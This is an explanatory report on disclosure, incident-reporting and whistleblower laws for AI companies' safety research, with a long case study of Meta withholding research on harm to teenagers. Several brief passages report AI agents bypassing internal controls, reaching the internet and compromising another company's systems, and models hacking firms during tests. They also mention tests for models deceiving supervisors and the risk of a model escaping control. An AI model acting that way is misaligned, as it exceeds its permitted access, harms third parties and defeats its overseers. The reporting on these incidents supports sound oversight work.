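# Disclosure, incident-reporting and whistleblower rules for AI companies' internal safety research

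## What AI companies know about their products' risks, and three kinds of rule to bring it out

Internal safety research is an AI company's work to find out whether its own products or models cause harm. It includes user surveys, experiments, analysis of conversations, tests of new models and records of what went wrong. Outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to get more of this research disclosed, and members of the US Congress have proposed others. Some of these rules require companies to publish or hand over safety information, some require them to report dangerous incidents, and some protect employees who speak up.

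The problem predates chatbots. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spent years studying how its apps affected young users, and much of that work became public only through leaks and lawsuits. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents during a stage called discovery. Discovery starts only after somebody has sued, which usually happens after somebody has been hurt.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should deal with the most advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. The public knew too little about where companies got their data, how they kept models safe and secure, how they tested them before release, and what effects the models had. Three months after the report, California enacted SB 53, the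 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its opening findings state that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that more access to information would increase public trust (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### What the companies study

The simplest method is for a company to survey its users about their mood, their sleep, or how hard they find it to stop using the chatbot. An outside pollster can ask the same questions, but the company can also link each answer to that person's record of use. It can then see whether people who talk to the chatbot for three hours a day answer differently from people who talk to it for ten minutes.

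Such a difference doesn't establish the cause, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. To test the cause, a company can run an experiment. It changes the product for a randomly chosen group of users, for instance by capping their daily time or making the chatbot less flattering, and compares them with users who got no change. Technology companies constantly run such trials to see which version of a feature keeps people longest, and they can use the same methods to measure harm.

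Conversation logs record what users typed and what the model answered. Staff can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over millions of conversations to estimate how many users mention suicide and how the model replied.

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it for dangerous abilities and conduct, checking whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or deceive the people supervising it. These tests can themselves cause incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes that case and a similar one at Anthropic, whose Claude models hacked into three companies'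 systems during cybersecurity tests.

Finally, companies keep records of incidents such as complaints, safeguard failures and near misses, including the write-ups staff produce afterwards. The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in partly because OpenAI announced it. When a near miss affects no other company, no one outside sees it.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat most of it

Anyone can buy a subscription and test a released model, and researchers outside the companies do this by putting test questions to it or posing as teenagers to see how a chatbot responds. But companies rarely share their logs, which hold private conversations. A company may also use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, and during that time outsiders can test it only by invitation.

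Serious testing of an AI model takes access that a researcher with an ordinary subscription almost entirely lacks. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release and, where security allows, access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with most of its guardrails removed.

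Harm to minors is also difficult for university researchers to study. A team that wants to know whether a chatbot harms fourteen-year-olds normally needs an ethics board's approval and parental consent, and no board would readily let it assign half the children to heavy use. A company with teenage customers already has heavy users and can vary a feature for some of them as part of ordinary product testing.

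So the companies hold the evidence and much of the skill needed to interpret it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma this creates for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. In this view, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence. It lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and gives public bodies some power to check.

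Others think the companies have already withheld too much information. In a letter to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The complaint is hard to assess because neither the groups nor their critics can say how much is missing without access to the companies' records.

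### Three kinds of rule

A *disclosure duty* is a legal obligation to give specified safety information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. The company must provide this information on a schedule or when it releases a product, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must publish a report with each new model of the most advanced class.

An *incident report* notifies an authority, by a set deadline, that a harmful or dangerous event has happened. Here too the company must provide the information, but the event triggers the deadline. California allows 15 days in most cases, and New York's law allows 72 hours.

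*Whistleblower protection* covers insiders who report wrongdoing or danger, whether within the company, to an authority or to the public. They decide whether and when to report. The law forbids retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or another penalty imposed because someone reported a concern. It may also limit what an employer can put in a contract. The best-known target of such limits is the non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company.

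Bommasani and colleagues recommended all three kinds of rule, and SB 53 includes all three. Combining them makes sense because each kind fails in some situations where another can help.

A company can satisfy a disclosure duty with a thin summary, which gives the regulator no way of knowing what the full study found. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this objection to California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group argues that the state has no systematic means of verifying compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, the disclosure duty works only as well as the protection for people who can report that what a company published is false.

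Incident-reporting rules cover only events that meet their definition of an incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI break-in, although the break-in was close to what the law's supporters had feared. Incident rules also do not cover dangers that a company discovers before an incident occurs. If a laboratory test shows that a model could do great damage, a duty to publish test results or a warning from an employee can reveal it.

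Whistleblower protection depends on someone who knows enough and is willing to risk a career. Most US statutes also protect only employees who report a violation of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A disclosure duty narrows this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and makes following them a legal duty, where it would otherwise be only a promise. As METR explains, a company that breaks its own procedures therefore breaks the law, and any employee in California who reports this to a government agency is protected.

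Federal law has long protected government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that workers at private companies generally have no equivalent protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who work on AI when they warn of such dangers.

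### Two families of harm

The laws treat two kinds of danger very differently. One is harm to individual users, especially minors, such as a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot or a person in crisis whom a chatbot encourages. The other is large-scale danger from a model's abilities or behavior, such as helping with a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without a human ordering it.

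SB 53 and similar laws deal almost entirely with large-scale danger. They apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In California, these are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of those duties concern *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

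California's threshold applies only to harm from a "single incident". Suppose that a chatbot contributed to the deaths of two hundred teenagers over a year, each in a separate conversation. The total would be four times the threshold, but no one death would come near it, and none would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. SB 53's opening findings refer broadly to research on the "impacts" of technology, but the duties it imposes are much narrower.

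European rules come closer to covering both. METR's comparison shows that the EU code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and makes a single death reportable. In the United States, harm to individual users falls mainly under consumer-protection law, private lawsuits and separate state laws on children and chatbots.

These risks also require different kinds of evidence. One successful test is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but showing that a chatbot makes teenagers unhappy requires thousands of users and a comparison group, because some teenagers would be unhappy anyway. That evidence usually comes from a study, which a company can quietly stop more easily than it can hide a break-in at another company.

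### An invented case: the halted study

In this invented case, a company runs a popular chatbot and is large enough to fall under California's heavier duties. Its researchers randomly choose several thousand users aged 13 to 17 and cap their daily time with the chatbot, while an equal number carry on as before. After six weeks, the teenagers without a cap are sleeping worse and reporting more thoughts of self-harm than those with one, and the gap is widest among the heaviest users. Managers stop the experiment early, and nobody publishes the result. One of the researchers thinks parents ought to know.

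The halted study is a hard test for all three kinds of rule. It involves harm to real users but no single event that anyone would call an incident, and the company may have broken no law by stopping it.

### The law in December 2026

No general duty under US law would bring the halted study out. Merken and Scarcella found no federal statute aimed at the developers of advanced AI and no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. What exists is a set of partial triggers, most of them older than modern AI:

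- Companies listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
- All 50 states require notice to people whose personal data has leaked, and federal statutes add duties in fields such as health care and finance.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards.

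Only the FTC's power is relevant to the halted study. If the company had told parents that its chatbot was safe for teenagers, the commission might have a case, but it would first have to learn that the study took place.

Congress has considered going further. One bill would make companies report behaviour such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. Another proposal would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. At the end of that month, AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

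Binding rules on frontier developers have therefore come from the states and Europe. The table lists the main ones, with the federal whistleblower bill for comparison.

| Instrument | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publication, incident reports, whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication, incident reports | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
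| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, reports to the regulator, incident reports | Binding since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Whistleblowers | Bill introduced May 2025; near-identical text offered as a defence-bill amendment in June 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315, which is close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. New York has begun to prepare for the same date. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's financial regulator has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

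## How Meta held back its research on young users

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said in 2021 that Meta had hired large teams of social scientists in the belief that knowing what was wrong with its products would lead the company to fix them. He added that the teams had run into the power of the growth and policy departments. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted him in its coverage of the first large leak of the teams' work.

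That leak came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave internal documents to Congress and the press. The documents include 19 studies, nearly all about teenagers or how Meta's apps affect well-being. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, gives the method and findings of each. Lawsuits have since added to the record, and a catalogue made at New York University lists 31 studies.

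### What Meta asked its users

In 2021 Meta asked 237,923 Instagram users whether they had experienced any of 22 kinds of harm in the past seven days. Staff called the survey BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to the company to work on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, told a Senate committee in 2023 that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in those seven days.

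A survey like this counts what users experience as harmful, whether or not a post or message breaks Instagram's rules. Béjar thought the company was paying too little attention to the difference between harmful experiences and rule violations. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about "a critical gap" between how Meta approached harm and how its users experienced it. The email was later released as *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Bejar, 2023).

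Of the 19 studies in Haugen's documents, these five bear most directly on mental health:

| Study | Participants | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic Facebook use, July 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, with a month of data on their activity | 3.1% blamed Facebook for serious problems with sleep, work or relationships; 4–6% among teenagers and young adults |
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive, October 2019 | 40 focus groups in Los Angeles and London; online survey of 2,503 people | 82% of teenagers had felt at least one emotional issue in the past month; most said Instagram was good for their mental health |
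| Hard Life Moments, November 2019 | 22,410 users in six countries, aged 13 and over | Instagram made body issues worse for one in three teenage girls |
| Negative social comparison, April 2020 | 36,000 teenagers in the US, UK and India | 37% of girls "often" or "very often" felt worse about their body or appearance because of other people's posts |
| Appearance comparison, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their looks with others', against 33% of all users |

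Haugen's disclosure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission prominently quoted one line from this research: "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." The figure matches the result of the Hard Life Moments survey, which covered 23 topics. For some topics, Meta also asked how intense the bad experience had been and how Instagram had affected it. The figure therefore probably describes girls who already had trouble with body image, rather than all girls on Instagram. If half of all girls had such trouble, for example, the figure would amount to about one in six girls overall.

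To answer, a girl also had to judge what caused her unhappiness. She may be right, but she can't compare her life with the one she would have had without Instagram. The same caution applies to two other figures in Haugen's disclosure: 17% of teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened eating problems, and 13.5% said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury.

Instagram's head of public policy, Karina Newton, replied in September 2021 that the company stood by the research but objected to the "negative light" in which *The Wall Street Journal* had presented it, as CJR reported. The documents partly support her objection. In another study from October 2019, which included an online survey in five countries, teenagers reported more benefits than drawbacks from social media, above all contact with friends. But the Deep Dive researchers also found that teenagers who were unhappy with their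 lives felt the app's bad effects more. If a product is pleasant for most teenagers but harmful to a minority, an average over all users can hide the harm.

In spring 2020 Meta's researchers surveyed about 100,000 people in nine countries and matched their replies to what each person had seen on Instagram. After allowing for age and other characteristics, the researchers found that people compared themselves with others more negatively after seeing fashion posts, selfies, polished celebrity pictures and posts with many likes. People felt better after seeing posts about gratitude or community. A follow-up in March 2021 showed that the topics most likely to make viewers feel worse about their bodies made up about a quarter of what users saw, and a third of what teenage girls saw.

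This is better evidence than a girl's own guess about the cause, but girls may follow more fashion accounts because they are already anxious about their looks. Meta also ran experiments, which avoid that problem.

### Project Daisy: a remedy that cost revenue

Project Daisy hid like counts on other people's posts, but users could still see the counts on their own. Meta had reason to try this because, in earlier research, 37% of teenagers who had started a post and given up said one reason was that it wouldn't get enough likes or comments.

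From 14 November to 25 December 2019, Meta gave 12% of Instagram's monthly users a prototype that hid like counts. In a parallel trial, it compared people using the prototype with people using the normal app, surveying both groups before the change, in the third week and in the seventh. Those with hidden counts cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their own totals with other people's. They were also more likely to notice a good effect on themselves. But users found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. That loss was only just distinguishable from zero, but the fall in advertising clicks, about 0.9%, was much more certain.

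Meta tested the same idea on Facebook, in Australia only, with samples of 20,732 and 8,275 users. Teenagers responded much as those on Instagram had, while older users had hardly worried about likes before the test. Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and Meta dropped the Facebook version.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram but called it "a judgment call". They cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. Meta planned to release the feature on 3 March 2020 but did not. A later internal document offered a choice between launching it with adjustments and blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an opt-in setting. The company explained that hidden counts had helped some people and annoyed others.

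*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* treats the delay and the choice of default as signs that commercial interests won. That is plausible, but a later internal analysis estimated that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by only 2%, and a company could reasonably make such a small improvement optional. The public could not judge between these explanations because Instagram's announcement mentioned mixed feedback but left out the revenue test.

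Other safety features reached users in weaker form than researchers wanted, according to testimony in August 2026. That month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over claims that it had broken consumer-protection law. An eight-person advisory jury heard the case, while Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the final decision (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026).

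Béjar, the first witness, testified that Meta did not use its safety research to improve its products, whatever it told the public. He said engineers had good ideas for keeping eating-disorder content away from young users, but after review each idea "got whittled down to a little pebble" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026)). He also said that most people never turn on optional safety settings, and compared them to an air bag that the driver has to switch on before every trip, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

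Some Meta staff had reached a similar view. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported that the states' lawyers showed the jury an internal document whose author called the company's reliance on opt-in tools "ineffective". A Meta director repeatedly answered "I don't know" when the judge and a lawyer for the states asked how many people had adopted Instagram's safety tools.

Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt did not dispute that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on the apps. He argued that the states and their witnesses merely disagreed with Meta about how to make improvements. On cross-examination, another Meta lawyer asked Béjar whether he had solved any of the safety problems he had worked on, and Béjar said none had been solved. His answer helps Meta on one point, since a feature can fail because the problem is hard, but it doesn't explain why the company kept choosing optional settings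 after its own staff found that few people used them.

### Project Mercury: a week without Facebook

Project Mercury is the real study most like the hypothetical one that was halted. Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others.

The details come from *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed that November for school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The districts accuse Meta of cancelling further work after the disappointing result and publishing nothing. Internally, Meta attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One staff researcher disagreed, writing that "the Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that Meta would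 look like the tobacco companies, which knew cigarettes were harmful and did not disclose it.

Horwitz (2025) first reported the filing for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Insurance Journal published a reworded version a day later as *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The two differ on important details, and the later wording is safer to rely on. In the first version, participants gave up both Facebook and Instagram, and staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, that the findings were valid. The second mentions only Facebook, describes a single staff member insisting on the findings, and leaves out Clegg.

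Some accounts date Mercury to 2019, but both versions of the Reuters story give 2020. The year doesn't affect the dispute over the study. The missing numbers matter more: neither version gives the number of participants or the size of any of the changes, so "lower" anxiety could mean a trivial or a substantial fall.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. The remark about the media narrative suggests the flaw might have been participants' expectations. People who give up Facebook for an experiment know they are doing so, and if they have read for years that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and report that they do, whatever the real effect. Drug trials can be biased in the same way when patients know they are taking the real pill.

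The problem is real, but researchers can address it by asking participants beforehand what they expect, running the study for longer, or measuring something less open to suggestion, such as sleep. According to the plaintiffs, Meta ended the line of research instead. If Meta doubted the result for scientific reasons, it had good grounds to repeat the experiment, and it had the users and money to do so.

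### How lawyers shaped the research

Jason Sattizahn says Meta later rarely had to stop a finished study, because lawyers could keep unwelcome results from emerging. Sattizahn worked at Meta for more than six years, part of that time as a virtual reality researcher. He is one of six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. After a Senate hearing on their allegations, he answered senators' follow-up questions in writing. His answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, describe how lawyers intervened at each stage of a study.

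In areas that Meta classed as "sensitive", including harm to children and emotional harm, lawyers reviewed the design of every project before it started. They told Sattizahn that some studies and methods were off limits because it would be "risky" for Meta to know what they would find. Others could go ahead only after he changed them to collect less incriminating data.

After one of Sattizahn's studies found that virtual reality psychologically harmed some users, particularly women, a Meta lawyer told him to delete every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. He objected that the company would no longer be able to learn how to prevent the harm. Sattizahn writes that the lawyer agreed, saying, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

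After researchers collected the data, lawyers ruled out certain analyses because the results might make a product look harmful. They then told researchers how to word their reports. Sattizahn says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed and edited the results of every report he published inside Meta after Haugen's disclosures in 2021. They also decided which colleagues could see those results.

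Meta sometimes deleted the data. In one interview, a mother agreed to discuss sexual harm involving a child under 13, and Sattizahn says the company erased the researchers' record of it because it was "too risky" to keep. When researchers resisted such instructions, he says, lawyers warned them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes".

Meta disputes much of this. It says its lawyers do not approve or reject research projects and never edit results. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. She denied any "blanket prohibition" on research about young children and described the researchers' evidence as "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Stone added that Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual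 reality since 2022.

Sattizahn replies that the privacy rules did not apply, because the team interviewed the mother, did not question the child and recorded nothing that could identify the child. He adds that the mother had consented in any case. If his account is accurate, Lever's explanation looks weak, but only the interview record could settle the matter, and Meta deleted it. Sattizahn also says that the six whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies and never claimed that Meta did no research. The number of studies suggests that Meta did not stop studying safety, but it doesn't show which questions the lawyers struck out.

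His evidence is stronger on what lawyers said to him and what they changed than on motive. He believes the aim was to let Meta deny knowing about the harm. A defence lawyer might call the same conduct ordinary caution at a company facing many lawsuits, where any written finding may be shown to a jury. The effect on the research would be much the same under either explanation.

In September 2021, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health altogether, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026).

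### What the leaders knew and what they said in public

Some findings reached the top of the company even though Meta restricted who could read reports. Béjar sent his October 2021 email to Zuckerberg and copied three other senior executives, with whom he had already raised the subject. The restrictions may have mattered more at lower levels. Sattizahn says researchers often lacked the explicit evidence they needed to persuade product teams to build safety features.

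After Haugen's disclosures, Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that it was "just not true" that Meta put profit ahead of safety. Asked about that post in court in 2026, Béjar called it inaccurate and said that safety had been "not a meaningful priority". His earlier email to Zuckerberg was much gentler and began by assuring Zuckerberg that he and his senior team "care deeply about everyone we serve". Meta can fairly point to the difference, but an employee who wants his chief executive to act has good reason to be polite.

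In their filing, the school districts also accuse Meta of misleading Congress by saying that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, although it had run Project Mercury. The research only partly contradicts that statement, because the published accounts of Mercury give no separate result for teenage girls, and the large surveys measured what girls believed Instagram did to them rather than its actual effects. Even so, Meta could have told Congress that 37% of the girls in one survey often or very often felt worse about their looks because of other people's posts.

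At a Senate hearing on 31 January 2024, Zuckerberg said that existing scientific work had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. This was a defensible description of the published research. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* cites work from Oxford University, the University of California, Irvine, and other institutions that found little evidence of such a link. But Meta had not published Mercury, so if the plaintiffs' account is right, the company had helped create the gap in the evidence that Zuckerberg cited.

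According to Sattizahn, Zuckerberg also testified that day that Meta did not instruct its teams to focus on engagement (how much people use its products). Sattizahn calls this false. He says managers told his team to tie all its work to engagement and said the order came from Zuckerberg. He knows of Zuckerberg's part only through those managers.

Two days before the hearing, Meta had announced a programme with the nonprofit Center for Open Science to let outside academics study Instagram and well-being. The center would choose the proposals, but Meta reserved the right to evaluate each request for data, which Sattizahn saw as a veto. The data would not include the posts people had seen, and Meta would combine some records before sharing them. Meta presented these limits as protection for users' privacy, a real concern when the records describe teenagers. The limits also prevented outside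 researchers from repeating a 2020 analysis in which Meta's own staff matched each person's answers to particular kinds of posts.

### The plan to discredit a critic

In October 2026 the court released documents that Meta had tried to keep confidential under attorney-client privilege, which normally protects requests for legal advice. The judge rejected Meta's claim of privilege. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who explained that Meta had copied lawyers into risky correspondence so that the privilege would cover it.

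The documents concern Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames social media for a decline in young people's mental health. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had an internal goal to get academics to "turn against" him and that it rebuffed staff who wanted to study the apps' effects on teenagers' health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026), quoting *The Guardian*, reports that employees discussed a "whisper strategy", and Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) dates the discussions to 2023.

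It is unclear how much of the plan Meta carried out. One executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a hostile piece, presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, says Meta never approached her to shape her public statements. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) writes that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan, yet now face doubts about their sincerity.

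Heer points out that Meta may have tried to influence academics and that Haidt's research may still be weaker than Haidt believes. The documents are evidence about Meta's conduct and don't show whether Haidt is right. But they make it harder to debate his work honestly, and Meta's unpublished studies might have helped settle that debate.

### Limits of the record

Nobody outside Meta has seen a representative sample of its research. Haugen chose which documents to take, and the lawyers in the later cases quote whatever helps their clients. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that California's lawyer told jurors at the 2026 trial about a Meta study titled "The young ones are the best ones", and that another internal document described teenagers as "hooked". Both phrases are damaging, but a title and a single word are weak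 evidence of what a study found.

The documents Haugen disclosed are less one-sided than their reputation suggests. They include commercial research on why young people use Instagram, a note on a statistical model for estimating which users are teenagers, and several findings of benefit, so they are harder to dismiss as a collection of the worst results. But they don't reveal how often Meta's research found harm, because nobody outside the company knows how many studies it ran.

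Many of the most serious claims are still allegations. Kerr reported in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* (2026) that lawyers for 29 states accuse Meta of covering up research that found Instagram addictive for teenagers. The school districts allege that the company designed its youth safety features to be ineffective and blocked tests of features that might slow its growth. Stone says that these claims rest on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", that the safety work is "broadly effective", and that the full record will show that Meta has listened to parents and made real changes for more than a decade.

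Since the first leak, Meta has defended itself by saying that its research was taken out of context. In November 2021 it circulated a statement inside the company in which Zuckerberg described Haugen's disclosures as "work taken out of context and used to construct a false narrative". Sattizahn replies that researchers know the context of their own studies better than a spokesman does. That argument holds for his own research but is weaker for Haugen's documents, many of which describe other people's research. But Meta could supply the missing context by publishing the studies in full. When the school districts' filing appeared in November 2025, the company instead asked the court to strike the underlying documents, although Stone said that it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

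The dispute over what Meta has handed over continued into November 2026. Haber's *Meta'nın gençlik dosyasında yüzde 93 şoku!* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes accusations that Meta wrongly withheld thousands of documents in the lawsuits over young people's mental health. Of the documents reviewed a second time, 93% are in dispute.

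## How long the research took to become public, and by what routes

Meta's researchers finished the Teen Mental Health Deep Dive in October 2019. The public first read about it 23 months later, in September 2021, and only because an employee had copied it. Few of Meta's studies have known dates for both when they were finished and when they became public. The table lists five that do. A study counts as public here from the first news report or testimony about it, even if the full document came out later or never.

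| Study | Finished | Public | Gap in months | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | October 2019 | September 2021 | 23 | Leak |
| Hard Life Moments | November 2019 | September 2021 | 22 | Leak |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | 59 to 70 | Discovery |
| Appearance comparison | February 2021 | September 2021 | 7 | Leak |
| BEEF survey | July 2021 | November 2023 | 28 | Testimony |

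The table shows a range for Mercury because Horwitz gives only the year of the project. The median gap is 23 months, but the usual delay is probably longer, because the table can include only studies that became public, and the gap for a study that is still secret grows every month. All 31 studies in the New York University catalogue became public through whistleblowers or lawsuits, according to its makers' After Babel article, *Mountains of Evidence*.

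Nor does the seven-month gap reflect any openness on Meta's part. The appearance study was simply still new when Frances Haugen took her copies.

### Leaks and testimony

Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation, could read the research on young users because Meta's internal network was open to most of its staff. She left in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages, and *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. She identified herself in a television interview on 3 October and testified to a Senate committee two days later.

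The Deep Dive was already 19 months old when Haugen left Meta, and it reached the public four months later. Most of the delay was the wait for someone with access to the research who was willing to risk leaking it. Haugen's disclosures probably made the next leak harder because, according to Jason Sattizahn, Meta's lawyers then tightened their control over who could read his reports.

Arturo Béjar first raised the problem inside Meta, emailing Mark Zuckerberg about the "critical gap" on the day Haugen testified. He testified to the Senate himself on 7 November 2023, so about 25 of the 28 months the BEEF survey took to become public came after that email. Raising a concern internally, as employees are usually advised to do, can delay disclosure by years even if nobody threatens the employee.

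Testimony also reveals less than a leak does. Béjar could tell senators what share of young teenagers had received unwanted sexual advances, but a percentage given at a hearing comes without the questionnaire or the full results. More of that material emerged when documents about the survey were unsealed in the states' lawsuit, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary of the findings by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

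The virtual-reality researchers took their complaints to the Senate in September 2025. It is harder to measure how long their findings took to become public, because lawyers had narrowed or forbidden much of the research they described, and a study that never took place has no completion date. If Meta deleted the record of the interview about a child under 13, as Sattizahn says, no later witness or lawsuit can recover it.

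### Discovery and the court's calendar

When a company hands over documents in discovery, its opponents' lawyers usually may not make them public, because the judge signs an order that lets each side mark documents as confidential. If a lawyer quotes a confidential document in a filing, the quotation is redacted in the public copy. Someone must then persuade the judge to unseal it, and the company can object.

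Project Mercury came out late in this process. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat's owner had asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling that would end the school districts' claims without a trial. To survive such a request, plaintiffs must show a genuine dispute about important facts. Six districts therefore set out what they had found in the companies' files. Their 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, includes about twelve pages on what Meta knew about harm.

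The federal courts had brought these lawsuits together before one judge in 2022, so roughly three years of Mercury's delay passed during the litigation. The date of publication depended on the court's timetable, and if Meta had settled with the districts a year earlier, the Mercury papers might still be confidential. Meta's opponents picked the few sentences that did become public. Meta opposed unsealing the documents they came from as widely as the districts asked.

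### From complaint to settlement

In May 2021, before the leak, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook (now Meta) to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). After the *Journal*'s articles that September, eight states led an investigation of the company, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Dozens of states sued in October 2023, accusing Meta of designing its apps to hook children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

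By suing Meta, the states could get a court to order the company to hand over internal files, which journalists cannot do. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, says that by the time of the trial the states' claims relied heavily on research and messages obtained through discovery. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one of the states' main arguments was that Meta's internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted publicly.

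Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial. She refused in June 2026, finding that the parties disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its users under 13. She also ruled that, if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for parental notice and consent (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

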